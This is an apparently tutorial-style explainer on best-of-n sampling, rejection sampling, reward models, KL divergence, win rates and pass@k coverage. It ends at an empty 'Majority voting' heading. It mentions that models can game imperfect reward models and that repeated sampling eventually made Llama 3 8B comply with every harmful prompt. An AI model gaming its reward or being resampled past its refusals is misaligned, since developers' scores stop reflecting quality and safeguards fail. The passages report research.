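# Best-of-n and rejection sampling: choosing among several model outputs and training reward models on the choices

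## What it means to sample several outputs and choose one

Large language models usually answer the same prompt differently each time. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation by drawing n answers to one prompt, scoring them all and returning the one with the highest score. Developers also use people's choices between pairs of answers to train reward models, which are networks that give an output a numerical score, and they sometimes train a model further on the best of its own answers. Engineers often call this kind of work rejection sampling. The name comes from a much older method in statistics and now covers three different procedures.

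### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a model how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. Four runs give the four answers below. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model can produce no others. The probabilities and scores are illustrative.

| | Answer | Probability | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours 25 minutes. | 0.4 | 1.1 |
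| B | 2 hours 25 minutes: 10 minutes to 15:00, 2 hours to 17:00, then 15 minutes. | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| C | 2 hours 35 minutes: 10 minutes to 15:00, 2 hours to 17:00, then 25 minutes. | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| D | It depends on the train. | 0.3 | −0.8 |

The probability column describes the model. Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over outputs, and it builds each output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a whole sequence as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ this gives

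$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A setting called temperature (T) affects how much the answers vary. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create completion* lists a range of 0 to 2 and describes 0.8 as more random and 0.2 as more focused. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely token at every step, so four runs would give more or less the same answer and there would be nothing to choose among.

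Each answer in the table is a candidate, one of several outputs sampled for the same prompt. The reference model is the unaltered model that generates the candidates. The selector chooses among the candidates, and may be a reward model, a test, a vote, another language model acting as judge, or a person. In this example, a reward model chooses B.

A reward model learns its scores from people's preferences, on the assumption that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. In *WebGPT*, a paper on an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) scaled the scores so that if B scores one point higher than A, the predicted chance of someone choosing B is about 73%. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions, because the gaps would stay the same.

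Candidate C is wrong but outscores A, which is correct but doesn't show its working. This can happen when annotators like to see the working. A verifier is a selector that assesses correctness instead. For the train question, a few lines of code could check the answer. Where no exact check exists, a network can estimate the probability that an answer is right. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert distinguishes such a network from a preference reward model by the training data each needs. The network needs single answers marked right or wrong, while the preference reward model needs pairs of answers with a preference between them.

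The selector makes a large difference in this example. On its own, the model is right half the time. If a program samples four answers and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, the reply is right about 58% of the time. But C makes up 42% of replies, up from 20%, because the program returns C whenever it is among the four answers and B is not. With an exact verifier as the selector, the reply would be correct 94% of the time.

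Selection has therefore changed the distribution of outputs, and KL divergence measures by how much. For a new distribution $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the new one gives more probability to outputs that were rare before. For best-of-four with the reward model above, it is 0.57 nats. For a system that always returned B, it would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. KL divergence measures only how much the distribution has changed, not whether the outputs have improved.

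Researchers usually use a win rate to measure whether outputs have improved. Judges compare one output from each of two systems on many prompts, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with each tie counting as half a win. A system with 60 wins, 10 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 65%. A win rate of 50% means that judges favour neither system overall.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the same ingredients to change the model itself. In the usual sequence, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first train a model on good example answers. They then ask annotators to compare pairs of outputs and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally they adjust the model's weights so that its outputs earn higher scores, while a penalty holds it near the reference model:

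$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is an approximation, and a model that drifts far enough can collect high scores without getting better. Best-of-n raises the same scores and leaves the weights alone, but it costs extra computation on every prompt.

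### Three procedures called rejection sampling

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. John von Neumann used it, and the idea goes back to Buffon's needle experiment in the eighteenth century. The method uses a target distribution $p$, a distribution $q$ that is easy to sample, and a constant $M$ large enough that $p(y) \le M q(y)$ for every $y$. It draws $y$ from $q$, accepts it with probability $p(y)/(M q(y))$, and draws again after a rejection. The accepted samples follow $p$ exactly.

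The train example shows how exact rejection sampling works. Say a developer wants A and B to appear 40% of the time each, and C and D 10% each. B's probability has to increase the most, from 0.1 to 0.4, so $M$ is 4. The procedure then accepts every B, a quarter of the As, an eighth of the Cs and a twelfth of the Ds. Getting one accepted answer takes $M$ draws on average, which is four here. The further the target is from the reference model, the more draws are rejected.

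Like rejection sampling, best-of-n draws many samples and keeps few, and Nakano and colleagues use both names for it, writing "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)". But exact rejection sampling evaluates each draw separately and may run for a long time before accepting one. Best-of-n always stops after n draws and compares them with each other, with no random acceptance step. Its final distribution depends on n, the scores and the reference model, rather than being chosen by the developer in advance.

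The third usage, more clearly called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, uses the selected answers as training data. Lambert's version generates many completions for each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and trains the language model on the top ones as if they were ordinary example answers. A user then gets a single sample from the trained model. Lambert lists WebGPT among the works that used this method, which seems to be a mistake, since Nakano and colleagues selected answers at the time of answering and describe their method as needing "no additional training".

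Branching differs from all of these because the selection happens before the output is finished. *AI Fan Fiction* (2020), a blog post on arr.am about writing stories with OpenAI's GPT-3 model, describes a script that offers twelve ways to continue a story by a few lines. The writer picks one (or asks for twelve more), the script adds it to the text, and GPT-3 continues from there. Over ten such steps, the writer reads 120 fragments to arrive at one of about 62 billion possible stories, but never sees what would have followed the rejected fragments. Best-of-n would instead generate complete stories independently and leave the choice to the end.

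### Early uses, 2020 and 2021

Outside developers began trying GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface in June 2020, and the interface had a setting named "best_of". OpenAI defined it as generating several completions on its servers, at most 20, and returning the one with the highest log probability per token. Averaging over tokens avoids penalising answers merely for being long. The choice therefore depended on the model's own probabilities, with no outside judgement of quality. This seemed to help on questions with a single right answer, but in poetry it made loops and memorised verse more likely. OpenAI has since labelled the interface "legacy", and its *Deprecations* page gave September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last three models listed for it.

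In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, selected outputs using reward models trained on about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned from examples.

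Best-of-n had a secondary role in that paper, as a way to test scoring rules. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning, kept the one that a given rule scored highest, and measured how often people preferred the result. The rules were three reward models and ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a substantially lower preference rate, than selection by any of the reward models. Best-of-n suits such a test because it uses only the order of the scores, so the rules can have different scales. The researchers called it an inefficient way to optimise, but at the same average reward, labellers judged its summaries to be about as good as those from reinforcement learning.

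WebGPT used best-of-n as its main method. Nakano and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of web browsing, then trained reward models on around 16,000 comparisons between answers. For each question, the system sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers at a temperature of 0.8 and returned the one the reward model ranked highest. Each sample could involve its own searches and sources.

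People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answer to the original model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone. The comparison was uneven because the best-of-64 system made 64 attempts at each question, while the model trained by reinforcement learning made one. Nakano and colleagues note this and suggest other reasons for the difference. With many attempts, the system can visit more websites and evaluate what it found in hindsight. The reward model had also trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable on such answers.

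The best-of-64 answers also beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The team trusted the 56% figure more because removing the references for the Reddit comparison had made facts harder to check, and the two kinds of answer still differed visibly in style.

With a given amount of computing power at answering time, the team could run a small model many times or a large one a few times. The team found it efficient to do some selection, "but not too much". The efficient combinations were 4 samples for the model with 760 million parameters, 16 for the one with 13 billion and 64 for the one with 175 billion.

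### Two uses of one choice

When a selector picks B for the train question, the user receives B. The choice can also be stored as a label recording that B beat A, C and D for this prompt, and a large collection of such labels can train a reward model.

The early projects used choices in both ways. Nakano and colleagues gathered many of their comparisons to evaluate models, then also trained the reward model on them to avoid wasting the data. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the cycle of choosing and training several times. An early reward model picked the best of eight summaries, labellers compared such picks with human-written summaries in 1,426 cases, and the results were added to the training data for later reward models. A later round included summaries chosen as the best of 512.

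Those labels were worth storing because they recorded human judgement. If the researchers had trained the reward model on its own picks as correct answers, it would have learned nothing new about what people prefer. Each time the writer of the GPT-3 story chose a continuation, the choice determined how the story went on. Saved together with the eleven rejected options, that choice would also show which of the twelve continuations the writer liked best.

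## How far best-of-n moves a model's outputs

On the train question, returning the best of four answers raises B's share of replies from 10% to 34% and cuts D's from 30% to under 1%. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so its effect on an output depends only on where the output's score ranks among everything the reference model might produce. This makes the method easy to analyse.

### From ranks to probabilities

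For an output $y$, let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than $y$. An output with $F = 0.9$ scores at least as well as 90% of draws. The best of n candidates scores no higher than $y$ only if all n of them do, and since the draws are independent, the chance of that is $F(y)^n$. Let $F^-(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores strictly lower than $y$. All n candidates then score lower with probability $F^-(y)^n$. If no two outputs share a score, subtracting one from the other leaves the chance that the best candidate is $y$ itself:

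$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and base most of their results on it. For answer B, $F$ is 1 and $F^-$ is 0.9, so best-of-four returns it with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.344. For the wrong answer C, the probability is 0.9⁴ − 0.7⁴, or 0.416.

A real model has a vast number of possible outputs, and on most open-ended prompts each has a tiny probability. $F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ then differ only by the small amount $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and the difference between their nth powers is close to that amount times the slope of $F^n$:

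$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \approx n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This is exact if scores vary continuously, so that there are no ties. With four candidates, an output at the top of the ranking becomes four times as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, one at the median half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile only 0.004 times as likely. Outputs above the 63rd percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

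Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, best-of-four gives one at most four times in a million.

### The win rate against a single draw

Suppose the selector's own scores decide a contest between the best-of-n output and one fresh draw from the reference model. An output at quantile $F$ beats the fresh draw with probability $F$, so the win rate is the average of $F$ over best-of-n outputs:

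$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Beirami and colleagues also give an argument for the win rate that needs no calculus. Comparing best-of-n with a single output from the same model involves n + 1 draws, each equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n has n of those draws, so it wins with probability n/(n + 1).

When the set of possible outputs is limited, best-of-n and the reference model can produce the same output and tie, so n/(n+1) is an upper limit on the win rate. On the train question, best-of-four has a win rate of 0.78, below the limit of 0.80. The win rate on this question cannot exceed 0.95 however many candidates the program draws, because the reference model also gives B one time in ten.

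Judges other than the selector may prefer the chosen output much less often. Under the formula, best-of-64 can win 98.5% of the time by the selector's scores, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single answers only 68% of the time. Reward model errors and disagreement among the human judges can each explain part of such a gap.

### The KL formula and why it is an upper bound

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of the reweighting factor, taken over best-of-n outputs:

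$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The first term, ln n, would be the full value if best-of-n made every returned output n times as likely. The second term corrects for most of them becoming likelier by a smaller factor.

Researchers used this formula for years to plot quality against distance from the reference model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 blog post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimisation a procedure has done. For a procedure that samples until an output is in a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Sampling until an output is among the best 1% therefore gives a divergence of 4.6 nats.

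Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. Even a system that always returned the better output would be only ln 2 (about 0.69) nats from the reference model, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

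The table compares the general limits with exact values for the train question, which has only four possible answers.

| n | Win rate, at most | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, train question | KL divergence, train question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 1.68 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.95 | 2.29 |

The true value cannot exceed the formula because the formula also counts movement that doesn't happen. The outputs can be arranged along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, each taking up a segment as wide as its reference probability. In the continuous calculation, best-of-n favours the right end of every segment over the left end. But each segment represents a single output, which has no better or worse parts. The proof compares the true value with the formula segment by segment and adds up the results.

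For long, varied outputs, the correction is negligible. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. With 16 candidates and δ at one in a million, the overstatement is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is less accurate for prompts with a few dominant answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on several prompts, using the model's own log probability as the score. On "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 candidates.

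The divergence can also rise in steps. In one constructed case with 200 outputs, the three best had probabilities of one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10. The divergence levelled off, then rose again when n reached about 1,000 and once more at about 100,000, as the samples began to include each better output.

A developer can get a safer estimate from the reference probability ε of the output that best-of-n returned. The average of $\ln\left[(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n)/\varepsilon\right]$ over many runs is never below the true divergence, but it can be almost one nat too high when outputs are rare. The paper also proposes a refined estimator that removes this excess and tracked the true value closely in the examples. The claim that this estimator's average is also never below the true divergence is unproven, though tens of thousands of random numerical trials support it.

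Published comparisons that used the old formula either overstated best-of-n's drift or got it right, so its trade-off between win rate and drift is at least as good as they reported.

### Whether another distribution would do better

Many other distributions are also 0.64 nats from the reference model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of the highest win rate among them.

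Their argument starts from the fact that the win rate of any distribution is the average of $F$ over its outputs. Maximising this average at a fixed KL divergence is equivalent to maximising it with a suitable penalty on the divergence, which is the RLHF objective with the quantile $F$ in place of the reward $r$.

The RLHF objective has a known solution. Write β for the strength of the penalty, as most of this literature does in place of τ. The best distribution is

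$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from $\pi^*$. The second part is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same. Researchers call $\pi^*$ a tilted distribution, because it tilts the reference model toward high rewards.

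With $F$ in place of $r$, and $c = 1/\beta$, the optimal reweighting factor is proportional to $e^{cF}$. Its win rate and KL divergence are

$$W = \frac{e^c}{e^c - 1} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = cW - \ln\frac{e^c - 1}{c}.$$

The optimum thus reweights outputs by an exponential function of rank, while best-of-n reweights them by a power of rank, and the two curves are very similar. At 0.64 nats, $c$ is about 4.9 and the optimal distribution wins 80.4% of the time, against 80.0% for best-of-four. The optimum multiplies the probability of the very top outputs by 4.95, compared with 4 for best-of-four, and leaves the very worst with 3.6% of their original probability, compared with none. The difference in win rate is largest at n = 2, where the optimum wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-two wins 66.7%.

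Making n random brings the curves closer still. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, which draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, with mean μ. Averaging over this number combines the power functions into the factor $(1 + \mu F)\,e^{\mu(F-1)}$, which contains the exponential that appears in the optimum. The paper finds the remaining loss negligible.

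The theorem of Gui and colleagues assumes that people prefer one output to another exactly when it scores higher. When a learned reward model selects the output, the theorem guarantees an efficient gain only as measured by that model's scores, and true quality may even fall. The proof also assumes that scores are continuous, but this matters less. Beirami and colleagues analyzed a model with just three possible outputs and found that best-of-n still came very close to the best achievable win rate at each level of drift.

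KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of what developers want to preserve. A small divergence should mean that most of the reference model's abilities survive, but Gui and colleagues found that trained models with similar estimated divergences could give answers of very different lengths. They see it as an advantage of best-of-n that it never optimises against such an estimate. The comparison doesn't count the n draws that best-of-n needs for each reply, so in the second half of their paper they train a model to imitate best-of-n without the extra draws.

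Win rate also counts a narrow victory the same as a huge one, so the method with the higher win rate can have the lower average score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) gives an example with three outputs that have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-four moves this model 0.42 nats and reaches an average score of 0.24, while the tilted distribution at the same distance averages 0.32. Best-of-four mostly raises the probability of the middle output, from 20% to 50%, because it uses only the ranking of the scores and not the size of the gaps between them. The tilted distribution leaves the middle output near 19% and puts 34% on the best one. Best-of-four still has the higher win rate, 72% to 67%.

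The two methods coincide only for one particular spread of scores. Setting $nF^{n-1}$ proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ and solving for $F$ gives

$$F = \exp\!\left(\frac{r - b}{\beta(n-1)}\right),$$

where $b$ is the maximum score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when scores are continuous. Under it, scores bunch just below the maximum and trail off downwards, while in the three-output example the excellent score is the rare one.

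Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the methods become alike for very long outputs. Earlier work had shown this for independent tokens, and they extend it to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of preceding text, with a reward that is a sum of local contributions. But the number of candidates must grow exponentially with length. At a drift of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token output needs about 22,000 candidates. The theorem is about divergence per token, so the total difference between the two distributions may not vanish.

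### Exact rejection sampling toward a chosen target

Exact rejection sampling can draw from the tilted distribution itself, using only the reference model and the scores. The general method accepts a draw with probability $\pi^*(y)/(M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The ratio of the two distributions is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so the smallest usable $M$ is $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score any output can get. The unknown $Z$ cancels, which leaves a simple rule:

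$$\text{accept } y \text{ with probability } \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the score is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If β is set so that exp(1/β) = 9, the procedure accepts every success and one failure in nine. Its acceptance rate is 0.1 + 0.9/9, or 20%, so an accepted output takes five draws on average. Successes account for 10 of those 20 percentage points, so half of the accepted outputs are successes.

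Best-of-five would succeed 41% of the time with the same scorer, and succeeding more than half the time would take seven candidates. Part of the difference is that best-of-n keeps drawing candidates after one succeeds. Best-of-seven would need 5.2 draws on average if it stopped at the first success.

Lowering β makes the procedure more selective, because each halving of β squares every acceptance probability. An output that scores two points below the maximum is accepted 13.5% of the time at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 0.5 and 0.03% at β = 0.25. If nearly all outputs score about that low, the average number of draws rises from 7 to 55 to roughly 3,000. In the example with successes and failures, the average could never exceed ten draws, because a tenth of outputs had the top score. With graded scores, the upper limit is one divided by the probability of the highest-scoring output, which may be enormous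 for a page of text. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong et al., 2023) describes low acceptance as the method's main difficulty and notes that $M$ often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If exact rejection sampling takes an average of M draws per accepted output, the KL divergence of the accepted outputs from the original model is at most ln M. Moving ten nats therefore takes at least 22,000 draws on average, while best-of-n takes about 60,000.

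The rule also requires $r_{\max}$, which nobody knows for a learned reward model. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) drew 64 candidates per prompt and used the highest score among those not yet accepted in its place. This makes the method approximate, because a 65th candidate might have scored higher and lowered the acceptance probability of all the others. They proved that the method becomes exact as the number of candidates goes to infinity. They used it to choose eight outputs per prompt for training, usually with β at 0.5.

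Liu, Zhao and colleagues interpret β as a measure of distrust in the reward model. The procedure accepts everything when β is very large, and only the top scorer when β is near zero, as best-of-n does. Their reward model picked the same summary as the human annotators in 73% of held-out comparisons, which is a reason not to set β near zero.

Exact rejection sampling is still used for unfinished outputs. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses it to draw continuations from the reference model in proportion to their probability times a score.

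A simpler accept-or-reject rule keeps the first draw whose score reaches a fixed threshold. If a share $w$ of the reference model's outputs qualify, the rule takes $1/w$ draws on average, and its win rate is $1 - w/2$. The KL divergence is $-\ln w$. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) derive this result for any yes-or-no condition on the output in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. The table below compares the rules for continuous scores, assuming that each output's rank is available to the program.

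| Procedure | Average draws | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| First draw from the top 25% | 4 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| First draw from the top 53% | 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Exact rejection sampling toward the win-rate optimum | 5.0 | 0.804 | 0.64 |

For the same four draws, the threshold wins more often than best-of-four but moves the model more than twice as far. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is better for limiting drift, while a threshold is better for raising scores on a limited computing budget. However, the threshold's running time is unpredictable.

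### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n combines the fixed budget of best-of-n with the adjustable target of exact rejection sampling. Verdun and colleagues define it as drawing n candidates from the reference model and then choosing among them at random, with candidate $i$ having probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

The parameter λ works like a sampling temperature applied to whole candidates. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the highest-scoring candidate. When λ is very large, every candidate has an equal chance, so the result is a draw from the reference model. The method doesn't require $r_{\max}$, because it compares the candidates only with each other.

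If λ stays fixed while n grows, the outputs approach the tilted distribution with β = λ. The reason lies in the denominator. Divided by n, it is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the candidates, and with enough candidates this average settles near $Z$, the constant that the tilted distribution requires. For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{n,\lambda}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right),$$

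where $\pi_{n,\lambda}$ is the distribution of the soft best-of-n outputs. Doubling the number of candidates halves the bound, and the paper shows that no faster rate than 1/n is possible in general. The average score also converges to its target at a relative rate of 1/n.

The number of candidates needed depends heavily on the constant in front of 1/n. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats from the target takes 28 candidates at λ = 1, about 3,700 at λ = 0.2, and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1. The method may do better than its guarantee, but it cannot match a target concentrated on rare outputs until those outputs appear among the candidates.

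For the model that succeeds 10% of the time, fixing the number of candidates lowers the success rate. With exp(1/λ) = 9, the target success rate is again one half, which exact rejection sampling reaches with five draws on average. Soft best-of-five succeeds only 30% of the time, because all five candidates fail in 59% of cases. With 100 candidates, soft best-of-n reaches 49%.

More candidates do not push soft best-of-n arbitrarily far from the reference model. For scores between 0 and $R$, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of

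$$\ln\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-R/\lambda}}.$$

As n grows, this levels off at $R/\lambda$. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the outputs stay within two nats of the reference model, however many candidates the program draws.

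## Finding a correct answer and recognising it

A sum, a proof or a program is usually either right or wrong, whereas win rates and average scores treat quality as a matter of degree. Drawing several candidates for such a task helps only if at least one is correct and the selector picks it. The chance that at least one of k candidates is correct is called coverage, or pass@k. The accuracy a user sees is coverage multiplied by the selector's hit rate, which is how often it picks a correct candidate when there is one. On the train question with four candidates, coverage is 94% and the reward model's hit rate is 61%, so the replies are right 58% of the time.

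### Coverage on one problem and on many

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Coverage is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 65% with 10 candidates and 99% with 44. If each has a 1% chance, reaching 99% takes 459 candidates, and at 0.1% it takes about 4,600.

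In practice nobody knows $p$. A researcher could draw N samples, count the C correct ones and put C/N into the formula, but the result would be too low on average. The formula flattens out as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced an estimator that avoids this bias:

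$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Each group is a representative set of k attempts, so the estimate is right on average. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simple formula would give 67%.

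Coverage averaged over many problems grows more slowly than the average $p$ suggests. Suppose half the problems have $p = 0.19$ and the other half have $p = 0.01$, so the average is still 0.1. Ten candidates then cover 49% of the problems, compared with 65% if every problem had $p = 0.1$, and 44 candidates cover 68% instead of 99%. By then the model has solved nearly all the easier problems, and each further attempt at the hard ones solves only about 1% of those still unsolved.

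### Coverage over thousands of samples

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who used five benchmarks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), formal statements to prove in the proof-checking language Lean, programming contest problems (CodeContests), and real bugs from GitHub projects (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, they drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two Llama 3 models. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code, they drew 250 from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

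Coverage rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. In all these figures, a fix counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests, and a developer with a new bug doesn't usually have such tests.

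Small models gained the most in relative terms. Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 samples. Some of that may be luck, because solutions are marked only on their final answer and 10,000 attempts allow many guesses. The researchers read 105 correct solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but they did not include Pythia in this check. On the programming contests, where guessing is much harder, none of the Pythia models solved any problems in 10,000 attempts.

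On most of the benchmarks, the negative logarithm of average coverage fell roughly as a power of the number of samples, $a k^{-b}$. When coverage is high, this quantity is nearly the same as the failure rate. A power law is surprising here, because on any single problem the failure rate falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to the very hard problems. The average failure rate is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over all problems, and for large k only problems with tiny $p$ still contribute. For those, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$. If the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $C p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate is about

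$$\int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 99. When b is 0.25, halving the failure rate takes 16 times as many samples.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires this kind of density near zero. On 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially. They found the same in data on repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with every prompt within the sampling budget. With no very hard prompts left, its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

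Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, also derived a power law, using a simple model of memorisation. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses an exactly solvable linear model in which more training leaves fewer hard cases, which changes how quickly pass@k rises.

### Exact checks

An exact check passes or fails each candidate, so the program can stop at the first pass. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the selector always finds a correct proof when the candidates include one, and accuracy equals coverage. The main risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended problem.

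Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, are less reliable than a proof checker. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. They also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, at least one such solution failed, in some cases because the problem allowed several valid outputs but the tests accepted only one.

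When a test rejects correct programs, the cost is mostly extra samples. Accepting wrong programs is worse, because it limits accuracy however many samples the program draws, as *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) notes in summarising the theory. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

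Suppose each sampled program is correct with probability p = 0.1, correct programs always pass the tests, and incorrect ones pass with probability f = 0.05. A program that passes then has a 69% chance of being correct. For a harder problem with p = 0.01, the chance is 17%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

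If no tests exist, a model can write them, but its tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the programs they check. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines tasks that involve a false premise, with 64 candidate programs for each task. Using more than five model-written tests did little to stop the selector from passing over correct programs. More tests help when the gaps in testing are random, but not when all the tests rest on the same mistake.

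### Majority voting

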